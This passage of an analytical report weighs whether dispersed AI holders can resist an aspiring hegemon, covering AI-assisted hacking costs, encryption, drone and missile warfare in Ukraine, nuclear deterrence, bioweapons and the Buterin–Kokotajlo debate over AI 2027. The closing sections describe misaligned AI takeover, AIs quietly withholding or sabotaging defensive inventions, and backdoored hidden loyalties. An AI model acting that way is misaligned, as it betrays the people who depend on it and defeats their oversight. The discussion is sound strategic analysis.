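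Much of the disagreement about the balance comes from considering different defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* distinguishes "leading-edge" organizations, such as the largest technology companies, from "trailing-edge" ones. Leading-edge organizations have strong security teams and can adopt new defenses quickly, so they can hope to approach defensive saturation. Trailing-edge organizations run old software, leave security jobs unfilled and put off updates. In the UK survey, only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor login, and 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

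*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that this neglect was often a reasonable bet. Vulnerable firms far outnumbered skilled attackers, most stages of an attack needed a person, and fear of prison deterred some people. Most vulnerable firms were safe because nobody got around to attacking them.

AI makes that bet much worse. An attack that costs $20,000 in skilled labor and has a one-in-ten chance of success pays only if the victim is worth more than $200,000 to the attacker. In the AISI test behind the December warning, the median cost per success for the better of the two models was $168, according to KBY Technologies. If each attempt cost that much and had the same one-in-ten chance, any victim worth more than $1,680 would be a reasonable target. Active defenders would raise the cost, but even if it were ten times higher, most small businesses would still be worth attacking. AI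 may also make attackers less afraid of prison, since investigators have often identified them by human habits such as reusing their own code.

An aspiring hegemon, unlike a profit-seeking criminal, has reason to attack even holders that aren't worth robbing. So years without a break-in are poor evidence that a weakly defended holder could resist one.

The NCSC's 2025 assessment predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-assisted attacks and a large number that don't. It rated the chance that everyone would have access to AI for defense by 2027 as remote, meaning at most about 5 percent on the British government's scale. The attack ratio for cyber is therefore likely to vary by target. The same attacker may face something close to saturation at a large software company and almost no resistance at a town hall.

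Shared software narrows this divide because a poor holder that uses a phone from a rich company benefits from that company's security team for free. It also makes the divide more dangerous, because a flaw in a common program exposes everyone who runs it. If an exploit for OpenEMR costs $10,000 to develop, and so does the repair, each works out to 10 cents for each of the 100,000 providers. But the attacker can use the exploit on all of them the same day, while the repair protects only those who install it. If only 32 percent of providers updated within two weeks, the share found in the British survey, 68,000 would still be vulnerable at the end of that time.

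Governments can provide some of what poor defenders lack. Britain has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that would detect and block attacks inside organizations across the country. Another £70 million will fund a center that would use AI to search for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The government also plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause, which would give them a stronger reason to find flaws before selling the software.

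Cyber Shield would be shared defense on a large scale. Holders could benefit from it without forming a coalition, but they would have to trust its operator. A network of agents that can block traffic inside thousands of organizations would be very useful to a government that wanted to dominate them, or to anyone who took over the network.

### Encryption as a lone defense

With encryption, one small holder can keep its data secret from an attacker of any size. A cipher scrambles data with a secret key. If the key is 128 bits long, that is, a string of 128 zeros and ones, there are

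2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38

possible keys. An attacker that knows no shortcut has to try them one by one, and on average will find the right one halfway through.

An attacker with enough computers to make a billion billion guesses per second would take about 5 trillion years to find the key. If each guess cost a billionth of a billionth of a dollar, the search would cost around $1.7 × 10^20, more than a million years of the world's current economic output. The holder can encrypt the file on an old laptop in less than a second.

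Longer keys increase this advantage with little extra work for the holder. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work, so ten more bits offset a thousandfold increase in a hegemon's computers. AES, the most widely used cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore takes the holder about 40 percent more work, but it multiplies the number of possible keys by 3.4 × 10^38. A large quantum computer would help the attacker only to a limited extent, because the best known quantum method needs about the square root of the usual number of guesses, which for a 256-bit key is still 2^128.

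All of this holds only if the key is random. A password of eight random lowercase letters has only about 209 billion possibilities. The attacker above would try them all in less than a millionth of a second, unless the software deliberately slows each guess.

An attacker can also get around the cipher by breaking into the holder's computer through a software flaw, then reading the files once the holder has unlocked them or copying the key. The data's safety therefore depends on the holder keeping the computer's software updated as well as on the encryption. A hegemon can also threaten the person who knows the key. It can delete the encrypted files without reading them, so holders need other defenses to keep their machines running.

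### Replacing a weakened cipher

The arithmetic above assumes that no shortcut exists, which nobody has proved for any cipher in wide use. (The one-time pad is provably unbreakable, but it needs a secret key as long as the message.) People trust AES because researchers have spent decades trying to break it and publishing what they found. A holder that encrypts its disk without coordinating with anyone still relies on that shared effort, and would be much less safe using a cipher it invented itself.

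Shortcuts are a bigger concern for RSA, an older system that lets strangers exchange keys and check each other's signatures. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. This is still much easier than trying every key, so RSA keys have to be longer than cipher keys to be equally secure. The US standards agency, NIST, rates a 1024-bit RSA key as roughly equal to an 80-bit cipher key, which makes it about 280 trillion times easier to break than a 128-bit cipher key. NIST's guidance ruled out new signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys after 2013, but older equipment may still depend on them.

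In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many 1024-bit keys in bulk. A computer normally accepts a software update only if it carries the developer's signature, so an attacker that could forge one might deliver its attack as an update, and the holders who update fastest would get it first. Bulk factoring could let a hegemon use one large computation against many victims, as it can with a reusable exploit. Neither finding is a reason to distrust a 128-bit cipher key.

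Findings that holders can't examine are more worrying. According to Digg, the New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had discovered. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, announced no pause. It said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

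That may well be true, and secrecy makes sense while a repair is under way. But it leaves most holders unable to judge whether their encryption is affected, while two companies and a government know more. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If an aspiring hegemon found a practical shortcut first, the attack ratio for that cipher could suddenly fall from enormous to below 1:1, and the victims would not notice. The attacker could also decrypt messages it had recorded years earlier.

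A weakened cipher is harder to replace when other people also have to switch. A holder can change the cipher on its own disk's files in an afternoon. It can also encrypt them with two unrelated ciphers and separate keys, so that an attacker has to break both. Messages are harder because the recipient needs software that supports the new cipher. If each of ten holders has an 80 percent chance of having switched, a given pair has a 64 percent chance of being able to use the new cipher, and all ten have an 11 percent chance of being able to use it together. If a holder keeps accepting the old cipher for partners who haven't switched, an attacker may be able to force its conversations back to the old cipher.

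A shared standard settles which cipher to use, but it takes time to agree on and longer to adopt. In 2016 NIST began looking for replacements for RSA that should withstand quantum computers, and it published the first standards in 2024. In 2005 researchers described a theoretical attack on SHA-1, which many digital signatures relied on, but the major browsers didn't stop accepting it for website certificates until 2017. That twelve-year delay was tolerable because practical attacks were also slow to arrive. AI that finds attacks faster would not make vendors, website owners and device makers change their equipment any faster.

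None of this requires a coalition whose members promise to fight. Holders need to use the same cipher, and each gains from adopting the one its partners use. But they must trust whoever chooses it, since a hegemon with influence over a standard could promote a cipher it already knows how to break. Open competitions reduce this risk by letting anyone try to break the candidate ciphers.

### What a holder can run alone

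Most cyber defenses combine something a holder can do by itself with something that others must supply:

| Defense | What the holder can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting stored data | Choose a long random key and guard it | A cipher that many people have tried to break |
| Reducing exposure | Take machines off the internet and keep offline backups | Nothing, but it loses the online services |
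| Repairing its own code | Search with AI and fix what it finds | A model able to find the hard flaws |
| Repairing open-source software | Fix its own copy | Maintainers who include the fix in later versions |
| Repairing commercial software | Install updates within hours | The vendor's patch |
| Sending private messages | Check that a key really belongs to the partner | A partner that uses the same standard |
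| Detecting intruders | Watch its own network | Reports of attacks on others |

A holder that encrypts its data, disconnects what it can and keeps good backups may survive attacks that would ruin a less careful one. These measures also make work less convenient, perhaps too much so for a business that operates online.

Better AI should let holders do more of this work themselves. AISI and the NCSC's joint *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists hardening systems and detecting threats among the jobs that AI could speed up. But a holder may not be able to use the best models. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic reorganized access to its flaw-finding models into three tiers in October 2026. Such limits keep attackers out, but they also let a company decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

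Defenders with privileged access have limited time to repair common software for everyone else. The NCSC expects open models to reach, at some point in 2027, the abilities that alarmed it in December. In Anthropic's ledger, confirmed patches rose by 412 between the two November counts. If those counts are comparable and that pace continues, the other 4,458 disclosed flaws will take about ten more months to patch, not counting new ones. Many of the flaws that privileged defenders have already found may therefore still be open when anyone can download a model that can find them again. A holder that depends on those programs can't get them patched sooner by spending more on its own defense, unless it spends the money on helping the maintainers.

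## Drones, missiles, nuclear weapons and seizure by force

Good encryption can't stop an army from bombing a holder's computers or the police from seizing them. Most of the recent evidence on physical attack comes from the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones have made land much harder to take but kept cities easy to damage.

### Drones at the front line

Russia's advance has slowed to almost nothing. It averaged 9.76 square kilometers a day in the first four months of 2025 and 2.9 in the same months of 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). In October, Russian forces lost 27 square kilometers more than they took (NV, *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses*, 2026). In November they gained just under 20. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles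 in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites a Ukrainian estimate of 68,104 Russian dead and seriously wounded that month. Ukraine has reason to estimate high, but if the figure is right, about 3,400 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded for each square kilometer of net gain.

Drones are much of the reason attackers advance slowly in Ukraine. Within 15 to 25 kilometers of the front, there are enough drones watching and striking to endanger any soldier or vehicle, and neither side can gather the troops for a breakthrough even 30 kilometers back. Russia has mostly sent infantrymen forward one to three at a time, to slip between Ukrainian positions and assemble behind them. It took 22 months to capture the town of Pokrovsk. Other causes of the slow advance include artillery, prepared fortifications and Russia's troop losses, which have reportedly exceeded its recruitment since December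 2025.

A defender keeps this protection only while its drones can match the enemy's. In March 2026, Ukrainian armored vehicles got 19 kilometers behind previously observed Russian positions. The Institute for the Study of War believes this would have been impossible under the conditions of 2025. Ukraine had prepared for months by destroying radars and air defenses and killing the operators of Russia's best drone unit. Neither side has yet turned such an attack into a deep advance.

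### The argument over a drone revolution

Some experts had expected drones to favor attackers, help weak forces against strong ones and make ground troops less necessary. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They described air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which aircraft try to get through unseen and ground troops try to stay hidden from them. They tested this idea on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. According to the summary of the evidence in Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare*, drones worked well only when skilled, well-equipped forces used them against much weaker enemies, and were less effective against advanced air defenses.

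An earlier version, by Calcara, Gilli and Gilli (2021), listed three findings, which have aged differently:

- Drones had not tilted the balance toward offense. For taking land, the war in Ukraine supports this even more strongly than the earlier wars did, since drones now seem to favor the defender.
- Drones had not narrowed the gap between strong and weak. This now looks doubtful, at least at sea, although Ukraine has had a great deal of foreign help.
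- Drones had not replaced close combat. This still holds, since infantry has to take and keep the ground, even if it arrives three at a time.

The study's scope explains part of the difference. In a later article, Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues (2023) made their case about medium-altitude drones such as the Turkish TB2 and the American Reaper, large aircraft that air defenses can shoot down. If drones are cheap enough to lose by the thousand, the defender may run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones. Still, Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, also found no revolution in the first two years of the war in Ukraine.

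### Ships and cities

The Black Sea is the best example of a weak state using cheap weapons against a strong one. In the 2024 interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, noted that Ukraine had very cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet without having a navy. Russia moved most of its larger ships from Crimea to Novorossiysk, farther east, but Ukraine attacked them there too. In December 2025, Ukraine's security service said that an underwater drone had crippled a submarine in that port, which Russia denied. Ukraine can use these drones to keep Russian ships away from its coast, though not to land an army in Crimea. This kind of defense is closer to what a small AI holder needs.

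Cities have done worse, although Ukraine seemed to be winning this contest in the spring of 2026, when Russia was mostly launching propeller-driven Shahed-type drones, which fly at 150 to 180 kilometers an hour. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes how Ukraine tracked them with radar, cameras and microphones, then launched small electric drones that steered themselves into the target. These interceptors accounted for more than 70 percent of Shahed kills in February, according to Air Force Times.

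Russia then switched to jet drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). The new models fly at 320 to 600 kilometers an hour and cost around $100,000, about a twentieth of the price of a cruise missile, according to *Infrastructure mission kill* (EPIK, 2026). They have repeatedly shut bridges in Kyiv without destroying them, because damage, safety inspections and alerts are enough to stop traffic. An attacker could similarly shut down a data center by repeatedly hitting its power supply.

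Ukraine has since learned to stop most of the jets too. It shot down about 55 percent of the 2,730 that Russia launched in September, and its commander-in-chief put the rate at 80 percent on December 6, according to Fenbert (2026) in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. But Russia was also launching more. In one week of late November, 255 got through even though Ukraine stopped 77 percent, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. At that pace, almost 1,100 would get through in a month, compared with roughly 1,230 in September. Civilian deaths in October were 95 percent higher than a year earlier, partly because of ballistic missiles.

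### The price of an interception

The cost of stopping the same drone depends on the weapon used. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* puts an American Patriot interceptor at over $3 million and a missile for the NASAMS system at slightly over $1 million, while an ordinary Shahed costs as little as $35,000 to make. Interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000 and succeed a little over 60 percent of the time, so each kill costs about $5,000 to $8,300.

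| Weapon used against a $35,000 drone | Cost per kill | Drone's cost compared with the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone | $5,000–8,300 | 4:1 to 7:1 |
| NASAMS missile that never misses | $1 million | 1:29 |
| Patriot missile that never misses | $3 million | 1:86 |

These ratios leave out sensors, crews and the damage a drone would do. Firing a Patriot at a Shahed can make sense if the Shahed is about to hit a power station worth far more than the missile. But a defender that has to do so every night will eventually run out of missiles. Just Security reports that Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in a year, and that Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months.

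The faster drones make Ukraine rely more on expensive weapons again. Stopping one costs between $2,000 and $4 million, according to *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026). F-16 fighters supplied by Ukraine's partners make 40 percent of the kills, but Ukraine is short of missiles for them. Ukraine can build cheap interceptors itself, but it needs allies for much of the rest.

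Allies may also need their missiles for their own wars. In early 2026, Iran launched more than 1,475 drones and 260 ballistic missiles at targets in the Gulf, and the United States and its partners used large numbers of Patriots to stop them. Small Wars Journal's *Burning Patriots, Borrowing Lessons* (2026) notes that Ukraine depended on Patriots too, and that the Pentagon and Gulf states were meanwhile asking Ukraine how to fight drones. Allies can share knowledge of how to build a cheap interceptor without losing it, but a missile used in the Gulf is no longer available to defend Kyiv. A coalition that relies on scarce missiles is therefore weakest when several members are attacked at once.

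### Missiles and swarms as numbers grow

To explain why missile defense may never reach saturation, Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If A missiles face D interceptors, spread evenly, the expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

P is the chance that one interceptor hits its target, and Q is the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it.

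If P is 0.7 and Q is 1, ten missiles against 20 interceptors produce 0.9 hits on average. If both sides have ten times as many, the ship takes an average of 9 hits, so proportional growth on both sides helps the attacker. To keep the average at 0.9 hits against 100 missiles, the ship would need about 390 interceptors, almost 20 times as many as before.

The defender could avoid this only by deploying interceptors so densely that they blocked every path to the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is unlikely, because the interceptors would obstruct and destroy one another, and a ship can carry only a limited number.

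Drones may do better as defenders. They can hover in one place, coordinate closely and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough defending swarm might cover every approach. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

Ukraine is only a partial test of saturation, because its interceptors chase single targets and don't form a wall. Its commander now reports stopping 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather. Even 95 percent isn't saturation if doubling the launches doubles the hits. Ukraine had also built its network around slow, noisy drones, so the network covered much less when Russia introduced jet-powered ones, a new kind of attack. A holder that has nearly saturated its defenses against one drone should expect a determined attacker to bring a different one.

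### Nuclear weapons as a substitute for defense

A state with no way to stop an attack can still be safe from conquest if enough of its nuclear arsenal would survive a surprise attack to destroy something the attacker values more than the conquest. Britain and France each always keep at least one missile submarine hidden at sea for this purpose, and French strategists have long called this strategy deterrence of the strong by the weak.

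Suppose a hegemon values conquering a state at V and would lose L in retaliation. Let s be the chance that some weapons survive and get through, and c the chance that the victim's leaders would use them. Attacking is then a bad bet if

s × c × L > V

If losing its main cities would be 50 times as bad for the hegemon as the conquest would be good, even a 3 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. The chance required depends on how much the hegemon wants the conquest, not on its budget. If the conquest would complete its control of the world, the value of the conquest (V) might be 20 and the loss from retaliation (L) 50, and the chance of retaliation would have to exceed 40 percent.

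Nuclear deterrence is probably the strongest case of a holder defending itself without allies, but only nine states have nuclear weapons. Others can rely on an ally's arsenal, which means joining a coalition and trusting the ally to risk its own cities for them.

Nuclear weapons also deter conquest much better than they deter smaller attacks. India and Pakistan struck each other with missiles and drones for four days in May 2025, though both have nuclear weapons. The following month, Ukraine attacked long-range bombers on their airfields with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. Nobody would expect a government to start a nuclear war over a bribed official or a stolen AI model, so an aspiring hegemon could try to gain control through many steps, each too small to justify nuclear war.

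### Whether AI could find hidden arsenals

Bombers parked in the open are the easiest part of an arsenal to hit. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles are safer because they are harder to find, but AI might help an attacker locate them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making hidden forces vulnerable. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a large lead in AI might let one state undercut its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

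The vulnerability of mobile launchers depends largely on how quickly an attacker can strike after locating them. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometers of its last known position after half an hour, an area of about 1,260 square kilometers. After five minutes, the area is only about 35 square kilometers. AI that immediately recognizes a launcher in a satellite image saves the time an analyst would have taken. But the attacker's missile still takes just as long to arrive, so the attacker still needs weapons close by or sensors that keep the launcher in view until impact.

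Submarines are harder to find. Light and radio waves don't travel far through seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and modern missile submarines are very quiet. AI can pick a faint signal out of noise only if a sensor recorded it, so a large fleet of cheap underwater drones carrying sensors could matter more than better analysis.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani replied to such fears in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). They think deterrence will probably survive even very capable AI, because the attacker must destroy nearly everything at once, the physical limits on sensing remain, and the other side can adapt. Edward Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that AI can also help the side that hides, by improving deception. For example, a state could send out decoy launchers and use its own AI to check whether they look real.

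The attacker's need for a near-perfect strike protects the victim. If an attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, it destroys all 20 only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it still fails nearly one time in five. But the chances may not be independent. A new sensor that reveals one launcher through its camouflage might reveal them all, and the victim might not know the sensor exists.

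Missile defense puts small arsenals at a further disadvantage. The warship formula favors the attacker as numbers grow, and for the same reason it favors the defender when few missiles arrive. Suppose a hegemon has 40 interceptors, each with an even chance of hitting. If 40 missiles survive its first strike, about 20 get through. If only four survive, it can fire ten interceptors at each, and an expected 0.004 missiles get through. A hegemon therefore needs to find only enough launchers for its defenses to handle the rest. Decoys would change these numbers a lot, but a state with one submarine at sea has much less room for error than a state with ten.

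### Biological attack

Offense probably has its clearest advantage in biology. A pathogen copies itself, so an attacker needs to make only a little, while the defender has to protect everyone the pathogen might reach. People can spread a disease for days before they feel ill, and developing a vaccine takes months. AI could lower the skill needed for an attack. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

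An aspiring hegemon could secretly vaccinate its own side against a disease before releasing it or threatening to. This would reduce the danger of the disease spreading back to that side and make the threat more believable.

The most useful protections work against diseases that nobody has identified yet. A holder can buy respirator masks, air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and a few months of food without asking anyone. It can't develop and test a vaccine by itself, but it can use one that someone else has developed and tested. Buterin also recommends monitoring wastewater for unusual pathogens, which works best as a shared defense with many open data sources. He estimates that basic measures of this kind would need at most $5 billion in government funding.

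He imagines a plague that kills 45 percent of those infected and that each patient passes to 18 others. The outbreak shrinks only if people prevent more than 17 of every 18 infections, or about 94 percent. If filters and masks stop 80 percent, each patient still infects 3.6 people and the disease keeps spreading. If they stop 95 percent, each patient infects 0.9 people and the disease dies out. A household with good masks may stay healthy either way, but if the disease keeps spreading, the household may soon have no electricity, hospital or food deliveries because the people who provide them are sick.

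### Holders who live under a government

Armies and nuclear submarines belong to states. They can help protect firms and citizens who hold AI from a foreign hegemon, but not if the aspiring hegemon is their own government or someone who has taken it over. That government can send police to a data center, order the utility to cut the power, freeze the company's accounts or arrest the people who run it, all without breaking into their computers.

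A large data center is almost impossible to defend against seizure by the government. It has a known address, and its huge supply of electricity comes through a few visible lines. Its owner may have spent billions on it, while the government needs perhaps a hundred officers and a court order, so the attack ratio is close to zero. Excellent cybersecurity doesn't change that. Encrypting the model can stop the government from using what it seizes, as long as nobody who knows the key gives in to pressure, but the company still loses its AI.

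Small holders are harder to find, and there are more of them. If a million households run AI at home and each search takes four officers one day, 100,000 officers would need 40 days to seize everything. A government could speed this up by checking electricity use and sales records, making a few arrests to frighten the rest, or using obedient robots if it had enough of them. Because it can visit the households one after another, their numbers protect them only if the later ones hide their machines or help the earlier ones.

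Running AI at home also takes electricity. Buterin asks whether every home and village could have independent solar power. A server with eight high-end AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, or 240 kilowatt-hours a day. With the equivalent of four and a half hours of full sun a day, it would need about 270 square meters of panels, plus batteries for the night. A farm or village could manage that, but most city apartments couldn't. A smaller model on a laptop uses very little electricity but would provide a much weaker defense.

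Keeping an encrypted copy of a model in another country makes seizure less final, though the owner then depends on the foreign host. Even powerful states can be vulnerable when they depend on foreign providers. When SpaceX blocked Russian users from its Starlink satellite internet service, Russian forces abruptly lost a service they had relied on at the front. The Institute for the Study of War thinks this helped Ukraine's counterattacks but wasn't their main cause. Russia's thousands of nuclear warheads gave it no way to make a foreign company restore the service.

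A firm depends mainly on other people to protect it from its own government. Judges can refuse to approve a seizure, officers can refuse to carry it out, and voters or strikers can pressure the government to abandon it. This works only if enough people expect others to refuse too, since a whole police force can stop a seizure by disobeying but a single officer would only lose their job. Most private holders therefore still face a collective action problem, even if they can easily defend themselves in every other way.

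## Scenario arguments about a single dominant AI holder

Nobody has yet faced an aspiring hegemon whose AI is far better than everyone else's, so people argue about that case by writing scenarios and disputing individual steps. The best-known dispute is about a scenario in which an AI that has escaped human control kills everyone in 2030. Much of that dispute also applies to a person whose AI obeys them, but some of the most important parts do not.

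### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, has promoted a program called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, since 2023. The "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin restates the core idea that people should build technologies that make defense easier relative to attack, and choose ones that don't give central authorities more power. The program covers physical defense, protection from disease, cyber defense and information defense. Buterin separates the last two by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, since they can usually agree about a hacker but often not about a propagandist.

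The program rests on Buterin's expectation that democratic and decentralized government will do well where defense is easy. Where defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest, or by someone who offers protection and then stays in power.

His main example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power and many people don't know who the president is. He gives part of the credit to good political strategy and much of the rest to the mountains. In a 2024 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that the mountains had protected the country while the Nazis surrounded it.

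Switzerland is weak evidence that holders can defend themselves alone. The cantons began as a defensive alliance in the Middle Ages, so the mountains were protecting a coalition. The mountains didn't stop France from conquering the country in 1798. When Germany surrounded Switzerland in the Second World War, the forces it would have needed for an invasion were fighting much larger opponents, so Switzerland never had to face a Germany that had already beaten everyone else.

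Buterin doesn't think power stays dispersed by itself. Ethereum's community tries to prevent any one program from running more than half of the network. The leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70 percent of the network to under 45, and Buterin attributes this to deliberate, coordinated effort, not to the market. AI holders may therefore have to work together to keep one of them from becoming dominant, long before anyone attacks.

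### The reply to AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In its darker ending, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, races against China and trusts an AI that is *misaligned*, meaning it has goals its makers didn't intend. By 2030, an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world. It releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone is carrying them, and sets them off with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

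In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

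He estimates that cleaner air could cut disease transmission fourfold, instant testing threefold and a simple boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, which he considers enough to stop even measles. One measles patient can infect up to 18 people who have no immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would be barely enough, and a tenfold reduction, the low end of his range, would be too little.

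On hacking, he expects that developers will eventually find nearly all serious flaws before they release their code. But he concedes that, in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws. This concession matters a lot for dispersed holders, because an aspiring hegemon with a private model would have that advantage.

To defend against superhuman persuasion, Buterin wants everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. The persuader would then face a person assisted by a slightly weaker AI, which the persuasion trials haven't tested. If time is short, he would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers whose decisions matter most.

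Buterin thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already has a powerful position, though he doesn't predict a clean victory for humanity. Suppose the AI values that position at 80 percent of what total control would be worth, and would lose everything if the attack failed. It should then attack only if its chance of success is above 80 percent. A rich, secure company might reason the same way, but a ruler about to lose an election or a company whose rivals are catching up has less to protect. If such an actor values its present position at 30 percent of total control, a 31 percent chance of success is enough.

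These defenses work on a large scale only under three conditions: local authorities that aren't all under the attacker's control run physical security, the attacker can't hack all their defenses at once, and it doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. Buterin thinks the first condition could go either way, since governments might get lazy and all depend on one contractor. A town that buys its own air filters still can't make neighboring towns choose a different supplier for their police drones.

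### Kokotajlo's challenge

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with much of this. He accepted that more time would leave more room for defense and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, and he shared the worry about the common assumption that building one hegemon is the only path forward. But he challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario, which would need a page on defenses people could start building immediately, a page on where events diverge from AI 2027, and one to three pages on why the misaligned AIs still haven't taken over by about 2035.

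He predicted that Buterin would have trouble making the order of events work. For example, somebody has to build the AI that helps officials resist persuasion, but in Kokotajlo's timeline nobody can do so until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI may already be working against anyone who tries. This is a fair challenge, because a defense can be feasible without anyone funding it in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked in the same discussion why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

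Kokotajlo also distinguished between surviving the first attack and winning the war. Even if France made its power grid impossible to hack, it would still have to beat an army of robots built by the economies of the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, suggested that governments might buy AI for their armed forces from several companies, so that no single AI controlled a whole army. That would help most if the different AIs didn't join forces.

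How much a lead matters depends on how AI improves. As Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours, if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same, but if growth itself speeds up as they improve, a small lead widens. Suppose the leader starts with 2 units of capability and a follower with 1, and each grows by 50 percent a year for every unit it has:

| | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
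|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 2:1 |
| After one year | 4 | 1.5 | 2.7:1 |
| After two years | 12 | 2.6 | 4.6:1 |
| After three years | 84 | 6.1 | 13.8:1 |

If an attacker always needs five times the defender's resources to win, the follower is safe for two years, after which the leader can defeat it. But if 5 units are enough for a full defense, the follower is safe by the third year, even though it is further behind than ever. Buterin makes this kind of argument about the second-strongest AI. The follower still has to survive until then. If a takeover requires 10 units, the leader can attempt it after two years, when the follower has only 2.6.

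Kokotajlo feared that even a six-month lead would be too long, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy nobody had prepared for or sabotage the preparations. Tom Davidson, in the same discussion, thought six months would be fine, since building physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover would take years. Davidson's argument is convincing for robot armies, which need factories, but much less so for hacking and persuasion, which mostly need computers that already exist.

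### Who builds the defensive tools

The commenter abramdemski raised what may be the most serious objection to Buterin's reply. In AI 2027, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and defensive technology would come from them. If a vaccine or a filter threatened their takeover, they could fail to invent it or deliver a poor version.

Davidson thought people might catch an AI that withheld good defensive ideas. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted this would settle anything. He compared it to OpenAI, which he said could do much more to prevent concentration of power. Outsiders can list the missing reforms, but they can't agree on whether the omissions reflect bad intentions or an ordinary difference in priorities.

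The objection is much weaker if every holder has an obedient AI. A holder who wants a filter that works will get the best one its AI can design. In AI 2027's darker ending, as Kokotajlo notes, nobody ever learns to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the scenario has no holders with obedient AIs.

But a loyal designer may be too weak to anticipate what the hegemon's AI will invent. The hegemon may also own the factory that makes the filters, or the company that trained the holder's AI. If it owns the company, it might have given the AI a hidden loyalty that appears only during an attack. abramdemski adds that even hundreds of AI companies would use similar training methods and data. A trick that makes one obedient AI disobey might therefore work on most of the others.

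Checking a design with several AIs from different makers would lower the risk of missing a planted flaw. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the hegemon has corrupted any given AI, and a flaw gets through only when every AI checking the design is corrupt. With three independently made AIs, the risk is 0.8 percent. If the same company trained all three, the risk may still be 20 percent. A holder that can't afford three independent AIs could ask other holders to check the design with theirs, which would be a form of shared defense.

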